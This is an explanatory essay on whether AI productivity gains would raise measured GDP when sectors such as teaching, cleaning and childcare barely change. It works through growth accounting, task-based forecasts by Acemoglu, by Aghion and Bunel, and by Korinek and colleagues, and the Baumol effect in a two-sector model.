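# Whether AI productivity gains would show up in GDP when some sectors barely change

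## The question and the measures it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up some work a great deal, such as writing software or summarising documents, and other work hardly at all. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, covers both kinds of work. How much the GDP figure rises depends on the faster work's share of the economy, what happens to the rest of the economy as that work speeds up, and how well statisticians measure the result.

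Suppose AI barely changes how many children a teacher can teach, how long a cleaner takes to mop a floor, or how many hours a childcare worker must spend watching a toddler. Could the country still become several percent richer, and if so, would the gain appear in the official figures?

The answer to both questions could be yes, since total output can rise without every worker producing more. But there is much less evidence for the whole economy than for single workplaces. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed the evidence in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation. A few case studies had convinced him that AI raised productivity in specific businesses, but he thought it was too early to be certain that it had any effect on productivity across the economy, let alone how large an effect.

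### Output, prices and hours

GDP is the market value of the goods and services that labour and property in a country produce, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* (2026), a data series on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. To avoid counting anything twice, statisticians credit each business only with its value added. A bakery that buys $40 of flour and power and sells $100 of bread adds $60 to GDP.

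The other measures are easiest to see in a very small economy. Suppose its people work 2,000 hours in a year and produce $100,000 of goods and services. The next year they work the same hours and sell their output for $107,100, but prices have risen 2 percent. Dividing $107,100 by 1.02 gives $105,000, so real GDP, the value of output adjusted for price changes, grew 5 percent. The price index used for this adjustment is called a deflator.

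Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. It also rose 5 percent, from $50 to $52.50, because hours did not change.

Why did it rise? People may have had more equipment to work with, or they may have got more out of the equipment and hours they had. Suppose that the amount of capital (machines, buildings, software) per hour grew 6 percent. Economists weight that growth by the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, which I will set at one third for the example, and get a contribution of 2 percentage points. This contribution comes from capital deepening, the growth in capital per hour. The 3 points left over are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is real output per unit of labour and capital combined:

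labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

5 ≈ 3 + (⅓ × 6)

Full versions of the sum add a term for the skills and experience of the workforce. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) applied this kind of accounting to the slowdown in US labour productivity growth that began in the mid-2000s. Slower TFP growth accounted for about 65 percent of the slowdown and slower growth in capital per worker for about a third, while the skills term hardly changed.

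AI can raise labour productivity through either channel. A company that installs new servers increases its capital per hour worked, while one that handles more insurance claims with the same staff and computers raises its TFP. A boom in data-centre building could therefore raise labour productivity even if nobody had learned to get more output from the same machines and hours.

The real growth and productivity figures in the example also depend on the deflator. Suppose statisticians estimated inflation at 4 percent when it was really 2. Measured real growth would be 3 percent instead of 5, labour productivity growth would also be 2 points lower, and TFP growth would be 1 percent instead of 3. People would be just as well off, but two thirds of their technical progress would be missing from the statistics.

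The adjustment for prices is also large in practice. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent that quarter and real GDP at 4.3 percent, so the prices of what the country produced rose by about 1.8 percent. The prices of what its residents bought, including imports, rose by 2.7 percent. Using the second index by mistake would have given real growth of about 3.4 percent.

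### A higher level or faster growth

A gain of "3 percent" can mean a single, permanent rise in the level of output, or a rise in the growth rate, which compounds for as long as the higher rate lasts.

Suppose that AI leaves real GDP 3 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. If the gain is spread evenly over the decade, it adds only about 0.3 percentage points to growth each year, raising it from 2 percent to 2.3 percent, for example. After ten years the economy is 25.6 percent larger than at the start, instead of 21.9 percent larger without AI. Growth then falls back to 2 percent, but GDP stays 3 percent higher than it would have been. If the extra 0.3 points had continued indefinitely, the gap would have widened to about 6 percent after twenty years and 9 percent after thirty.

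Speed also affects whether the gain is visible. If the same 3 percent arrived within three years, it would add a percentage point to annual growth during that time, and economists would be much more likely to notice it. Spread over ten years, it would be a small change in a growth rate that already varies a good deal.

An extra three percent of US GDP would be about $0.9 trillion every year, based on average GDP of $30.9 trillion over the four quarters of 2025. That average is from the official series, as reprinted in *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page on the financial data site Equibles. At the annual rate of $33.0 trillion first estimated for the third quarter of 2026, three percent would be about $1 trillion.

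Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group reports that US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent a year from mid-2022. If that difference of 0.7 percentage points lasted a decade, he calculates, GDP per head would end up 7 percent higher than otherwise. An AI gain of 3 percent over ten years would be less than half that size, whatever caused the faster growth since 2022.

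### How much each sector weighs

A sector's share of GDP depends on its value added, which is the sum of what employers pay their workers, the surplus left to the owners, and taxes on production less subsidies. A sector with low wages and a small surplus can therefore employ many people but make up little of GDP.

Private education, health care and social assistance together accounted for 8.7 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026). These sectors had about 16 percent of all jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Neither figure includes public schools and public hospitals, which the official tables count under government.

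The Bureau of Labor Statistics' detailed industry table, which lists jobs alongside gross output, allows a similar comparison for more sectors. Gross output is the full value of what a sector sells, including the materials and services it bought from others (the bakery's $100, not its $60), so a sector's share of gross output only approximates its share of value added. The approximation is fairly close for some of the sectors here. For example, private education, health care and social assistance made up 8.5 percent of gross output in 2025 and 8.7 percent of GDP. It would be poor for a sector such as manufacturing, where purchased inputs make up much of the value of sales. The shares below include both public and private schools and hospitals, and they value output at constant prices.

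| Sector, United States, 2025 | Share of jobs (%) | Share of gross output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Education, public and private | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Health and social care, public and private | 14.4 | 8.5 |
| Child daycare (part of the line above) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cleaning, landscaping and pest control | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Construction | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Accommodation and food services | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| Information | 1.7 | 6.7 |
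| Finance and insurance | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Education, health and social care, cleaning and related services, construction and hospitality account for about 38 percent of jobs but only about 20 percent of gross output. Information, finance and professional services, where Syverson found the highest rates of AI adoption, account for 12 percent of jobs and almost 23 percent of gross output. The National Academies describe a similar imbalance for hospitality, health care, transportation, construction and government services, which all had below-average productivity growth between 2005 and 2019. These sectors accounted for nearly a quarter of output and about 37 percent of hours worked.

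So weighting sectors by jobs makes it look harder than it is for gains in a few sectors to show up in GDP. If information, finance and professional services were the only sectors to gain from AI, and their share of GDP were the same as their share of gross output, they would have to produce about 13 percent more to raise GDP by 3 percent. Weighting them by jobs would put the required increase at 25 percent.

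A sector that doesn't grow holds back GDP growth in proportion to its share of the economy. In the second quarter of 2026, real value added grew at an annual rate of 2.5 percent in private services, 2.3 percent in private goods production, and less than 0.1 percent in government, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Real GDP as a whole grew 2.2 percent. Government, which includes the public schools, made up about 11 percent of GDP in 2023, according to the bureau's table *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024). If government had grown as fast as the private sector, GDP growth would have been roughly a quarter of a percentage point higher.

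A sector can account for a large share of output without having much work that AI could speed up. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, real estate, rental and leasing had 1.4 percent of jobs and 7.0 percent of gross output in 2025. Much of that output is rent, which landlords collect regardless of how quickly the paperwork is done.

The table also sorts people by employer rather than by the work they do. A cleaner on a hospital's payroll appears under health care, and a family's nanny appears under private households, so the lines for cleaning and daycare leave out many of the people who do that work. Each sector also includes different kinds of tasks. Besides teaching, a teacher plans lessons and writes reports. A clinic sends out bills, and a management consultant spends hours in meetings that go no faster than they used to. A task is exposed if AI could do it or speed it up, whether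 or not anyone yet uses AI for it. Nearly every sector has exposed tasks, but in different amounts.

### Three questions inside the puzzle

People who disagree about AI and GDP are often answering different questions. One is whether the gains exist at all. An experiment may find that an analyst finishes a report in half the time with AI, but output rises only if the analyst or someone else puts the saved time to productive use, and it rises by less if a colleague spends an hour correcting mistakes.

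Another question is whether the gains that do exist add up to much. The simplest method multiplies each local gain by its share of the economy and sums the results, as in the 13 percent calculation above. The formal version is Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes. When changes are large, the shares change too. As faster sectors become more productive and their products cheaper, the slow ones can take up a growing part of spending and employment, which slows aggregate growth. This is called the Baumol effect, and it is the main reason to doubt that teaching, cleaning and childcare can be ignored just because they make up little of the economy today.

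A gain in total GDP may still be hard to detect. Real GDP growth rose from an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 4.3 percent in the third, a change seven times as large as the 0.3 points a year in the example. Statisticians might be unable to distinguish a real gain of 3 percent over a decade from ordinary variation, or a faulty deflator could hide part of it. It is just as easy to credit AI with growth it didn't cause. The pickup in US productivity that Syverson describes began when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy, so something other than AI probably started it.

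## Adding up gains from tasks to the whole economy

Suppose a country spends $100 a day producing everything it makes, including $5 on processing insurance claims. If AI cuts the cost of processing each claim by 20 percent, the country can process the same claims for $4 and use the freed $1 worth of labour and equipment to make something else. Total output rises by about 1 percent, which is claims processing's share of costs (5 percent) times the saving (20 percent).

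A forecaster doesn't need to know whether the claims handlers will go on to sell policies, fit kitchens or handle more claims. In a competitive economy, a dollar's worth of labour and equipment produces about a dollar's worth of goods in any industry, because if it produced more somewhere, firms there would already have hired it away. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, gives the general result that the whole economy's gain in TFP is the sum of small local gains, each weighted by its share of the economy.

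Because the gains add up, a sector that gains nothing contributes zero and leaves the other sectors' contributions alone. Suppose office work makes up 30 percent of costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper. Factory work makes up another 30 percent and becomes 2 percent cheaper. Teaching, cleaning, childcare and similar work make up the remaining 40 percent and don't change at all. The total gain is

(0.30 × 10) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.40 × 0) = 3.6 percent

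If the last group had also become 10 percent cheaper, the total gain would have been 7.6 percent. Because teaching and cleaning did not change, the country gains only the 3.6 points from its offices and factories, which is 4 points less.

Nobody knows the saving on every task, so forecasters of AI's effects work with averages:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those on which people use it × cost saving per use × labour's share of costs

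Multiplying the first two terms gives the share of the economy's tasks that people do with AI. The formula includes the labour share because most trials of AI measure working time. If a claims handler needs 27 percent less time for a claim, the wage cost of the claim falls by 27 percent, but the office rent and electricity costs stay the same. When wages are a little over half of all costs, the total cost falls by only about 14 percent.

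### One formula, two forecasts

The method became popular through Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated as a working paper in April 2024. Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the four inputs at 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Two French economists, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula two months after the working paper and got a gain ten times as large:

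0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, sets the two lists of inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks on which AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
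| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Each disagreement is far less than tenfold, but the ratios multiply. Exposure and use matter most, and together they multiply the gain by 6.5. Changing only exposure from the 20 percent in Acemoglu's list to 60 percent would raise the gain to 2.0 percent, and also changing use from 23 percent to 50 percent would raise it to 4.3 percent.

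The 20 percent exposure figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who rated tasks by whether a large language model could substantially cut the time they take. Aghion and Bunel preferred Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities jobs require rather than at tasks and found about 60 percent of US work exposed. This figure is a share of tasks, but the formula uses a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assumed the two were similar, which is true only if exposed tasks aren't concentrated in a few sectors.

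The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues give a range of answers, so they don't settle whether 60 percent is too high or 20 percent too low. In a more recent model based on the published version of those ratings, 20 percent is the low end of what is feasible and 50 percent is close to the high end.

To estimate the share of exposed tasks on which AI is worth using, both forecasts start from Svanberg and colleagues' (2024) study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. At the prices of the time, AI would have been cost-effective for US firms on only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that keeping this figure for ten years means assuming that AI won't get cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year. Svanberg and colleagues project that the share would reach about 50 percent within a decade at that rate, or 80 percent if costs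 halved every year. Aghion and Bunel add that AI had improved faster at language than at vision.

The objection about falling prices seems right, but the calculation assumes that people use AI for a task as soon as it would be profitable. If firms take years to reorganise around a tool that is already worth buying, 50 percent is too high for the tenth year, even if the price forecast is correct.

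The smaller differences are easier to explain. Acemoglu averaged the savings from two trials. Aghion and Bunel added a third, on programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow. The labour share of 57 percent comes from Acemoglu's working paper, and using it instead of 53.5 percent gives that paper's original result of 0.71 percent.

Aghion and Bunel also ran the formula with the lowest and then the highest inputs they found in the literature, and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year. They call their figure of 0.68 a median estimate, but they calculated it from one chosen set of inputs rather than taking the median of a distribution.

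One check is to look at earlier technologies. Annual labour productivity growth rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the United States during the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s, and by about 1.3 points in Europe when factories electrified in the 1920s. These figures are a useful guide to what AI could do only if it turns out to be a major technology, which is disputed.

Other forecasts made with the formula fall between these two. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists several. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumed that 40 percent of GDP was exposed to AI but kept the 23 percent figure for AI use, and projected a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035. A study for the European Central Bank projected a gain of about 2.9 percent over ten years for the euro area.

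By the same formula, a gain of 3 percent would require people to do about 21 percent of the economy's tasks with AI, using Acemoglu's cost saving and labour share, or 13 percent using Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu's inputs imply that the share of tasks done with AI will reach 4.6 percent within the decade, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30 percent.

### Two groups of workers and three scenarios

The forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel each use a single set of inputs for a whole decade. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the inputs change month by month until 2030, and models what happens to jobs, wages and investment over that period.

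Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published the paper in September 2026 through its Anthropic Institute. An AI company benefits when people expect a great deal from AI, and some of the paper's inputs come from data on how people use Claude. However, the paper gives all its equations and inputs, so a sceptic can change any number and see how the results change. It presents the scenarios as illustrations and attaches no probabilities to them.

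The model divides workers into two groups. The cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4 percent of US workers. "All other occupations" include builders, cleaners and childcare workers, and the model assumes that AI has no direct effect on their productivity. Teachers count as cognitive workers, but AI can affect only part of cognitive work in any year. For example, it could help teachers plan lessons without changing how they teach them.

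Two shares describe how far AI has spread. The first is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, where a task is a type of work such as reviewing a contract. The second, the diffusion share, is how often people use AI when they do those tasks. If AI can review contracts but lawyers use it for four in ten, the diffusion share for that task is 40 percent.

For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14 percent of tasks and that people used it in 10 percent of cases. They derived the 14 percent from records of Claude's use at work, counting a task as half affected when Claude only assisted. The 10 percent is a judgement based on US Census Bureau surveys. About 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but those firms use it for only a few of their tasks, and not every time.

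Multiplying the two shares gives 1.4 percent of all work, far below the 13 to 21 percent needed for a 3 percent gain. With the paper's range of savings per use, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026.

From there, both shares follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. The ceiling for affected tasks is all cognitive work, and the ceiling for diffusion is every case. The authors chose three sets of values for 2030, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks by the start of 2030, people use it in 40 percent of cases, and the saving is 0.45. The paper works the formula through for this case:

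0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The 0.6 is labour's share of income. The 0.45 is in logarithms, so it isn't directly comparable with the 27 and 40 percent in the earlier forecasts. It means that the cost of doing the task once falls by 36 percent, so the same money buys 57 percent more of it. The result is a TFP gain of about 3 percent, even though AI plays no part in 88 percent of the economy's work and doesn't directly affect the jobs of more than a third of workers.

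Much of this gain comes late. In the paper's curves, people do about 4 percent of all work with AI at the start of 2028, so the TFP gain is still under 1 percent then. The share of work done with AI reaches 12 percent two years later. According to Korinek and colleagues, the three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so we can't learn much from 2026 output data about which one is closest to reality.

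| United States at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per use (logarithms) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that needs no worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
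| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

To compare these figures with the older forecasts, the MIT Stone Center converted them to annual rates over the six years from 2024. The TFP gain is 0.12 percentage points a year in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.10 in the extreme one. The modest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's forecast, and the substantial one is slightly below Aghion and Bunel's. Only the extreme scenario falls outside the range of the older forecasts.

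Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expected AI to do, and fed the answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 percent. These results are informative about public opinion, but most respondents had no special knowledge of how firms adopt technology.

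### Why GDP rises more than TFP

In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3.1 percent and GDP by 8.3 percent. TFP contributes roughly 3 points of the GDP increase and capital deepening roughly 5.5, while having more people out of work subtracts about half a point.

Any rise in TFP also leads to some extra capital, because machines and buildings that produce more become more profitable and investors add to them. By the growth accounting in the previous section, each extra 1 percent of capital adds about 0.4 percent to output when capital receives 40 percent of income. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, output growth equals TFP growth divided by 0.6. A TFP gain of 3.2 percent would then raise GDP by about 5.4 percent. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66 percent and Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 6.8 percent are also for TFP alone, so the GDP gains they imply are larger.

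Automation adds to this. In the substantial scenario, three quarters of the work done with AI no longer needs a worker. The people who used to do it move to other jobs, while computers do their old work. The country gets the output of both, but it has to build and pay for the computers. TFP growth leaves out the contribution of that added equipment, and GDP growth includes it.

A country whose GDP rises by 8.3 percent in this way is better off by less than 8.3 percent, because people have to save or borrow to buy the equipment and replace it as it wears out. Workers also gain much less than owners of capital. In the substantial scenario, total labour income ends up 1.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and capital income 18.9 percent higher.

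The model makes a very demanding assumption about how quickly the country could build capital. Its capital stock without AI is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so an increase of 13.8 percent is worth almost half a year's GDP, or roughly $16 trillion at the size of the US economy in late 2026. Almost all of that capital would have to be added between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, which would take additional investment of about an eighth of GDP every year.

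Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital respond more strongly than past saving would suggest, because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance from all over the world and install within a year or two. In their main version, capital grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what its owners can charge for its use, and GDP gains 8.3 percent in the substantial scenario. If capital grows by only 1 percent, the gain falls to 6.4 percent. If investors supply any amount at an unchanged return, it rises to 10.0 percent. In the extreme scenario, the same change of assumption raises the gain from 21.3 to 43.3 percent.

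In the substantial scenario, GDP still rises by several percent under all of these tests. It rises by only 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, so the answer still depends mainly on how much work people do with AI and how much they save by using it.

### How far the sum can be trusted

Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66 percent is too high, because the early evidence comes from easy-to-learn tasks, which have a clear measure of success that an AI system can learn from. Many other tasks depend on context and have no such measure. A teacher deciding how to handle a struggling pupil, for example, may never find out whether another approach would have worked better. Acemoglu lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent to allow for smaller savings on hard tasks.

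One reply is that the trials tested AI systems from 2023 or earlier, while the forecast covers ten years. Tasks that were hard for those systems may not be hard for later ones. Workers also improve with practice. Aghion and Bunel cite a trial among customer service staff in which the productivity gain grew from 14 percent in the first month to about 25 percent after three months.

Some evidence suggests that large time savings on selected tasks shrink in ordinary work. Estimates based on people's conversations with Claude suggest a gain of 1.6 in natural logarithms, which would mean getting almost five times as much done. The field trials and company data that Korinek and colleagues rely on support a gain of only 0.30 to 0.45, or about 35% to 57% more work done.

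The distinction between easy and hard tasks matters more for the large forecasts than for Acemoglu's. If people use AI for less than 5 percent of all work, they can mostly stick to tasks that suit it. At 30 percent, as Aghion and Bunel project, they would have to use it for many harder tasks too, and the average saving would probably fall below 40 percent.

The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new medicines and services that nobody could offer before. The forecasts are therefore too low if AI leads to many valuable new products. Not every new product benefits people, though. Acemoglu gives the example of algorithms for manipulating people online, which can earn revenue and so add to GDP while leaving people worse off.

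Faster research could matter even more, because better ideas can keep raising productivity long after every firm has adopted AI. Aghion and Bunel left this effect out, so they call their estimate a possible lower bound. But they are cautious about how soon the effect would appear. AI can suggest millions of new materials, for example, but somebody still has to make and test them.

Korinek and colleagues included research in their model and found that it added very little by 2030. The model sets research spending at a fixed share of GDP on any given date, so an 8 percent gain in GDP means 8 percent more research. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 1.76 percent a year, which makes the stock of ideas only 0.2 percent larger after a few years. Even in the extreme scenario, it is just 0.6 percent larger. But the model doesn't let research speed up AI itself, except through its initial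 assumptions about AI's progress. Korinek and colleagues think their result is probably a lower bound, and more than one of the economists who commented on the draft thought it was too low.

Those comments appear in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model. Some reviewers regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Several wanted it made clearer that the model ignores the demand from building data centres. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Acemoglu was among the reviewers, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

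The paper lists other limitations of its model, which leaves out business cycles, financial crises and political reactions, and treats computers and buildings as the same kind of capital. The model also assumes that robots will not improve rapidly, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. Capable robots would allow AI to do cleaning and construction work, so leaving them out lowers the estimated total gain.

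Hulten's theorem also requires efficient markets, in which freed labour and equipment quickly move to equally valuable uses. In practice, an employee who finishes early may not take on other work, and a laid-off accountant may spend months looking for a job. The model by Korinek and colleagues allows for unemployment, so it gives an idea of how much such delays reduce GDP gains. When they made the wages of cognitive workers much slower to adjust, so that firms laid off more people, the GDP gain in the substantial scenario fell from 8.3 to 7.7 percent. In the extreme scenario, the gain was 36.6 percent with fully flexible wages and 29.2 percent with very rigid ones.

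The formula has no term for market power, which is another departure from efficiency. Aghion and Bunel worry that the large technology firms, which already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, could keep out new competitors. They think this happened after the digital boom of the 1990s, when a few very successful firms first raised productivity growth and later discouraged others from entering their markets.

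Finally, the theorem is exact only for very small changes, because it keeps every task's share of the economy fixed. When AI makes a task much cheaper, people usually spend a smaller share of their money on it, so further savings on that task matter less. Korinek and colleagues therefore also solved their model exactly, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which means that people switch only a little towards cheaper tasks. In the substantial scenario, the exact TFP gain is 0.029, compared with 0.032 from the simple formula. In the extreme scenario, it is about 0.12, compared with 0.144. These errors are small next to a tenfold disagreement about the inputs, but they would be larger if people switched even less.

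## How far slow sectors hold back the total

If AI let insurance staff handle twice as many claims an hour, insurers could afford to pay them more. Nurseries would then have to raise wages too, or lose staff to better-paid office jobs. Insurers could cover the higher wages from higher output, so a claim needn't cost more to process. But nursery staff would still look after the same number of toddlers, so fees would have to go up.

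The economist William Baumol described this process in the 1960s, and live music became the standard example. Musicians take as long to perform a piece as they did centuries ago, but their wages rise along with those in industries that have become more productive (EBSCO, *Baumol's cost disease*).

The effect of the new prices depends on how families and firms respond. Most parents can't replace childcare with cheap insurance, so they pay the higher fees and spend more of their income on childcare. Few people want twice as much insurance just because it is cheaper, so insurers need fewer staff, and some of the workers they let go find jobs in childcare. Childcare, the slow sector, ends up with a larger share of both spending and jobs.

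When the fast sector's share of spending falls, the whole economy grows more slowly, because that sector's gains have a smaller weight in the total. Suppose one sector grows by 5 percent a year and has 60 percent of spending, while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Total growth is then 3 percent. If the growing sector's share falls to 50 percent, total growth falls to 2.5 percent, even though the sector itself still grows by 5 percent.

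The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), determines whether the fast sector's share of spending falls. It is the percentage change in the relative quantities people buy when relative prices change by 1 percent. If σ is 0.5 and insurance becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to childcare, people buy about 5 percent more insurance relative to childcare, so they spend a smaller share of their money on insurance. If σ is 1, the extra quantity exactly offsets the lower price and the shares stay the same. If σ is above 1, the fast sector's share grows and there is no drag.

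### What happened in earlier decades

US computer and electronics manufacturing is an extreme case. *Miracle or Myth?*, a presentation of research for the OECD (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025), reports that total factor productivity in this industry rose by around 800 percent between 1995 and 2007. The industry's share of value added fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent.

Even so, the industry's contribution to the total was large. Its ninefold rise in productivity, weighted by an average share of just under 2 percent of the economy, added about 4.4 percent to GDP over twelve years. If the share had stayed at 2.2 percent, the gain would have been about 5 percent, so the Baumol effect reduced it by roughly half a percentage point.

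In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus tested the theory on US industries from 1948 to 2001. The relative prices of industries with slow productivity growth clearly rose, as Baumol predicted, and their real output fell relative to other industries. Their share of the economy grew, which tended to lower overall productivity growth.

In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (2022), Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi measured this drag by calculating how fast TFP would have grown if 63 US industries had kept the shares of value added they had around 1950. TFP grew by 0.57 percent a year from 1949 to 2019, but with fixed shares it would have grown by 0.81 percent. The difference of 0.24 points a year left TFP about 15 percent lower in 2019 than it would otherwise have been.

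The drag from the Baumol effect peaked at 0.48 points a year in the 1980s and had fallen to 0.13 points by the 2010s. It is comparable in size to the AI gain of 0.3 points a year from the opening example, but it should not be subtracted from that gain. This drag comes from decades of uneven progress in farming, manufacturing and services, and the growth rate of about 2 percent to which forecasters add AI's contribution already includes it. Only the additional drag that arises because AI raises productivity more in some sectors than in others should be subtracted.

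Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They argue that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however good machines become at everything else. In their model, automated goods become cheaper and take up a smaller share of people's spending, but machines also take over more tasks, which raises that share again. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly automation spreads, and Aghion and colleagues think economists don't know enough to settle that.

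In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. GDP grows steadily, and workers continue to earn about two thirds of all income even as they do less and less of the work, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

### A two-sector economy

A small model shows how much slow sectors hold back the total for AI gains of different sizes. Suppose 60 percent of spending goes on work that AI improves, such as office work, and 40 percent on work that doesn't change, such as childcare and cleaning. Labour is the only input, and workers move freely between the sectors, so everyone earns the same wage.

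Let A be output per hour in the improving sector, as a multiple of its starting level. If wages stay at a dollar a minute, the price of office work falls to 1/A of what it was and the price of childcare doesn't change. Combining the two prices according to how readily people substitute between them shows how much more the same wages can buy:

total output, as a multiple of its start = [0.6·A^(σ−1) + 0.4]^(1/(σ−1))

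For example, suppose output per hour doubles in the improving sector and σ is 0.5. Total output is then multiplied by (0.6 × 2^(−0.5) + 0.4)^(−2) ≈ 0.824^(−2) ≈ 1.47, a rise of 47 percent.

| Output per hour in the improving sector | Total output, σ = 0.3 | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times its start | 1.058 | 1.058 | 1.059 |
| 2 times | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
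| 10 times | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Grows without limit | 3.7 | 6.25 | no limit |

In the last column, the spending shares stay at 60 and 40 percent, so there is no Baumol effect. Comparing the other columns with it shows how much the effect reduces growth in total output. When the improving sector gains 10 percent, total output rises by 5.8 percent with the effect and 5.9 percent without it. When that sector doubles its output per hour, the total rises by 47 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 52 percent without the effect. The slow sector barely reduces modest gains, but it limits very large ones. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output could never exceed 6.25 times its starting level, even if office work became free and instant.

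Slow sectors hold back the total only slightly at first, because spending shifts toward them gradually as productivity in office work, the improving sector, rises. Office work still has 59 percent of spending after a productivity gain of 10 percent. Its share falls to 51 percent after productivity doubles and to 32 percent after a tenfold gain, so further progress in office work adds less to the total.

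People also get more childcare and cleaning in this economy, because some office workers move into those jobs. When output per hour in offices doubles, the share of people working in the slow sector rises from 40 to 49 percent, and the sector's output rises by 21 percent. So AI can increase the supply of these services without making anyone faster at providing them, as long as former office workers are willing and able to do the work.

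### When workers can't move

Filippucci and colleagues' supplemental appendix on AI and productivity shows that keeping workers in fast-improving sectors would not raise growth. The movement of workers into slow sectors is therefore not itself the problem, though Baumol's account can give that impression. If workers cannot leave the improving sector, it produces more than people want at current prices. Its prices then have to fall even further, and its share of spending shrinks more than it would if workers had left.

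The two-sector economy can be solved again with 60 percent of workers stuck in the improving sector:

| Output per hour in the improving sector | σ | Total gain if workers move | Total gain if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent higher | 0.5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 10 percent higher | 0.1 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Doubled | 0.5 | 47% | 43% |
| Doubled | 0.1 | 44% | 11% |

A large loss requires both very low substitution and workers who can't change jobs. If only one of these is true, most of the gain remains. With a 10 percent improvement, almost 5 percent remains even when both are true. At an elasticity of 0.5, only about 1 percent of all workers have to change jobs for the economy to get the full benefit of an improvement that small.

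*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model, which combines estimates of AI's effect on productivity in 65 US industries. AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, which would make TFP about 9 percent higher by the end. Knowledge-intensive services gain the most and manual work the least. The Baumol effect stays small if buyers substitute readily enough between industries, or if labour and capital can move freely.

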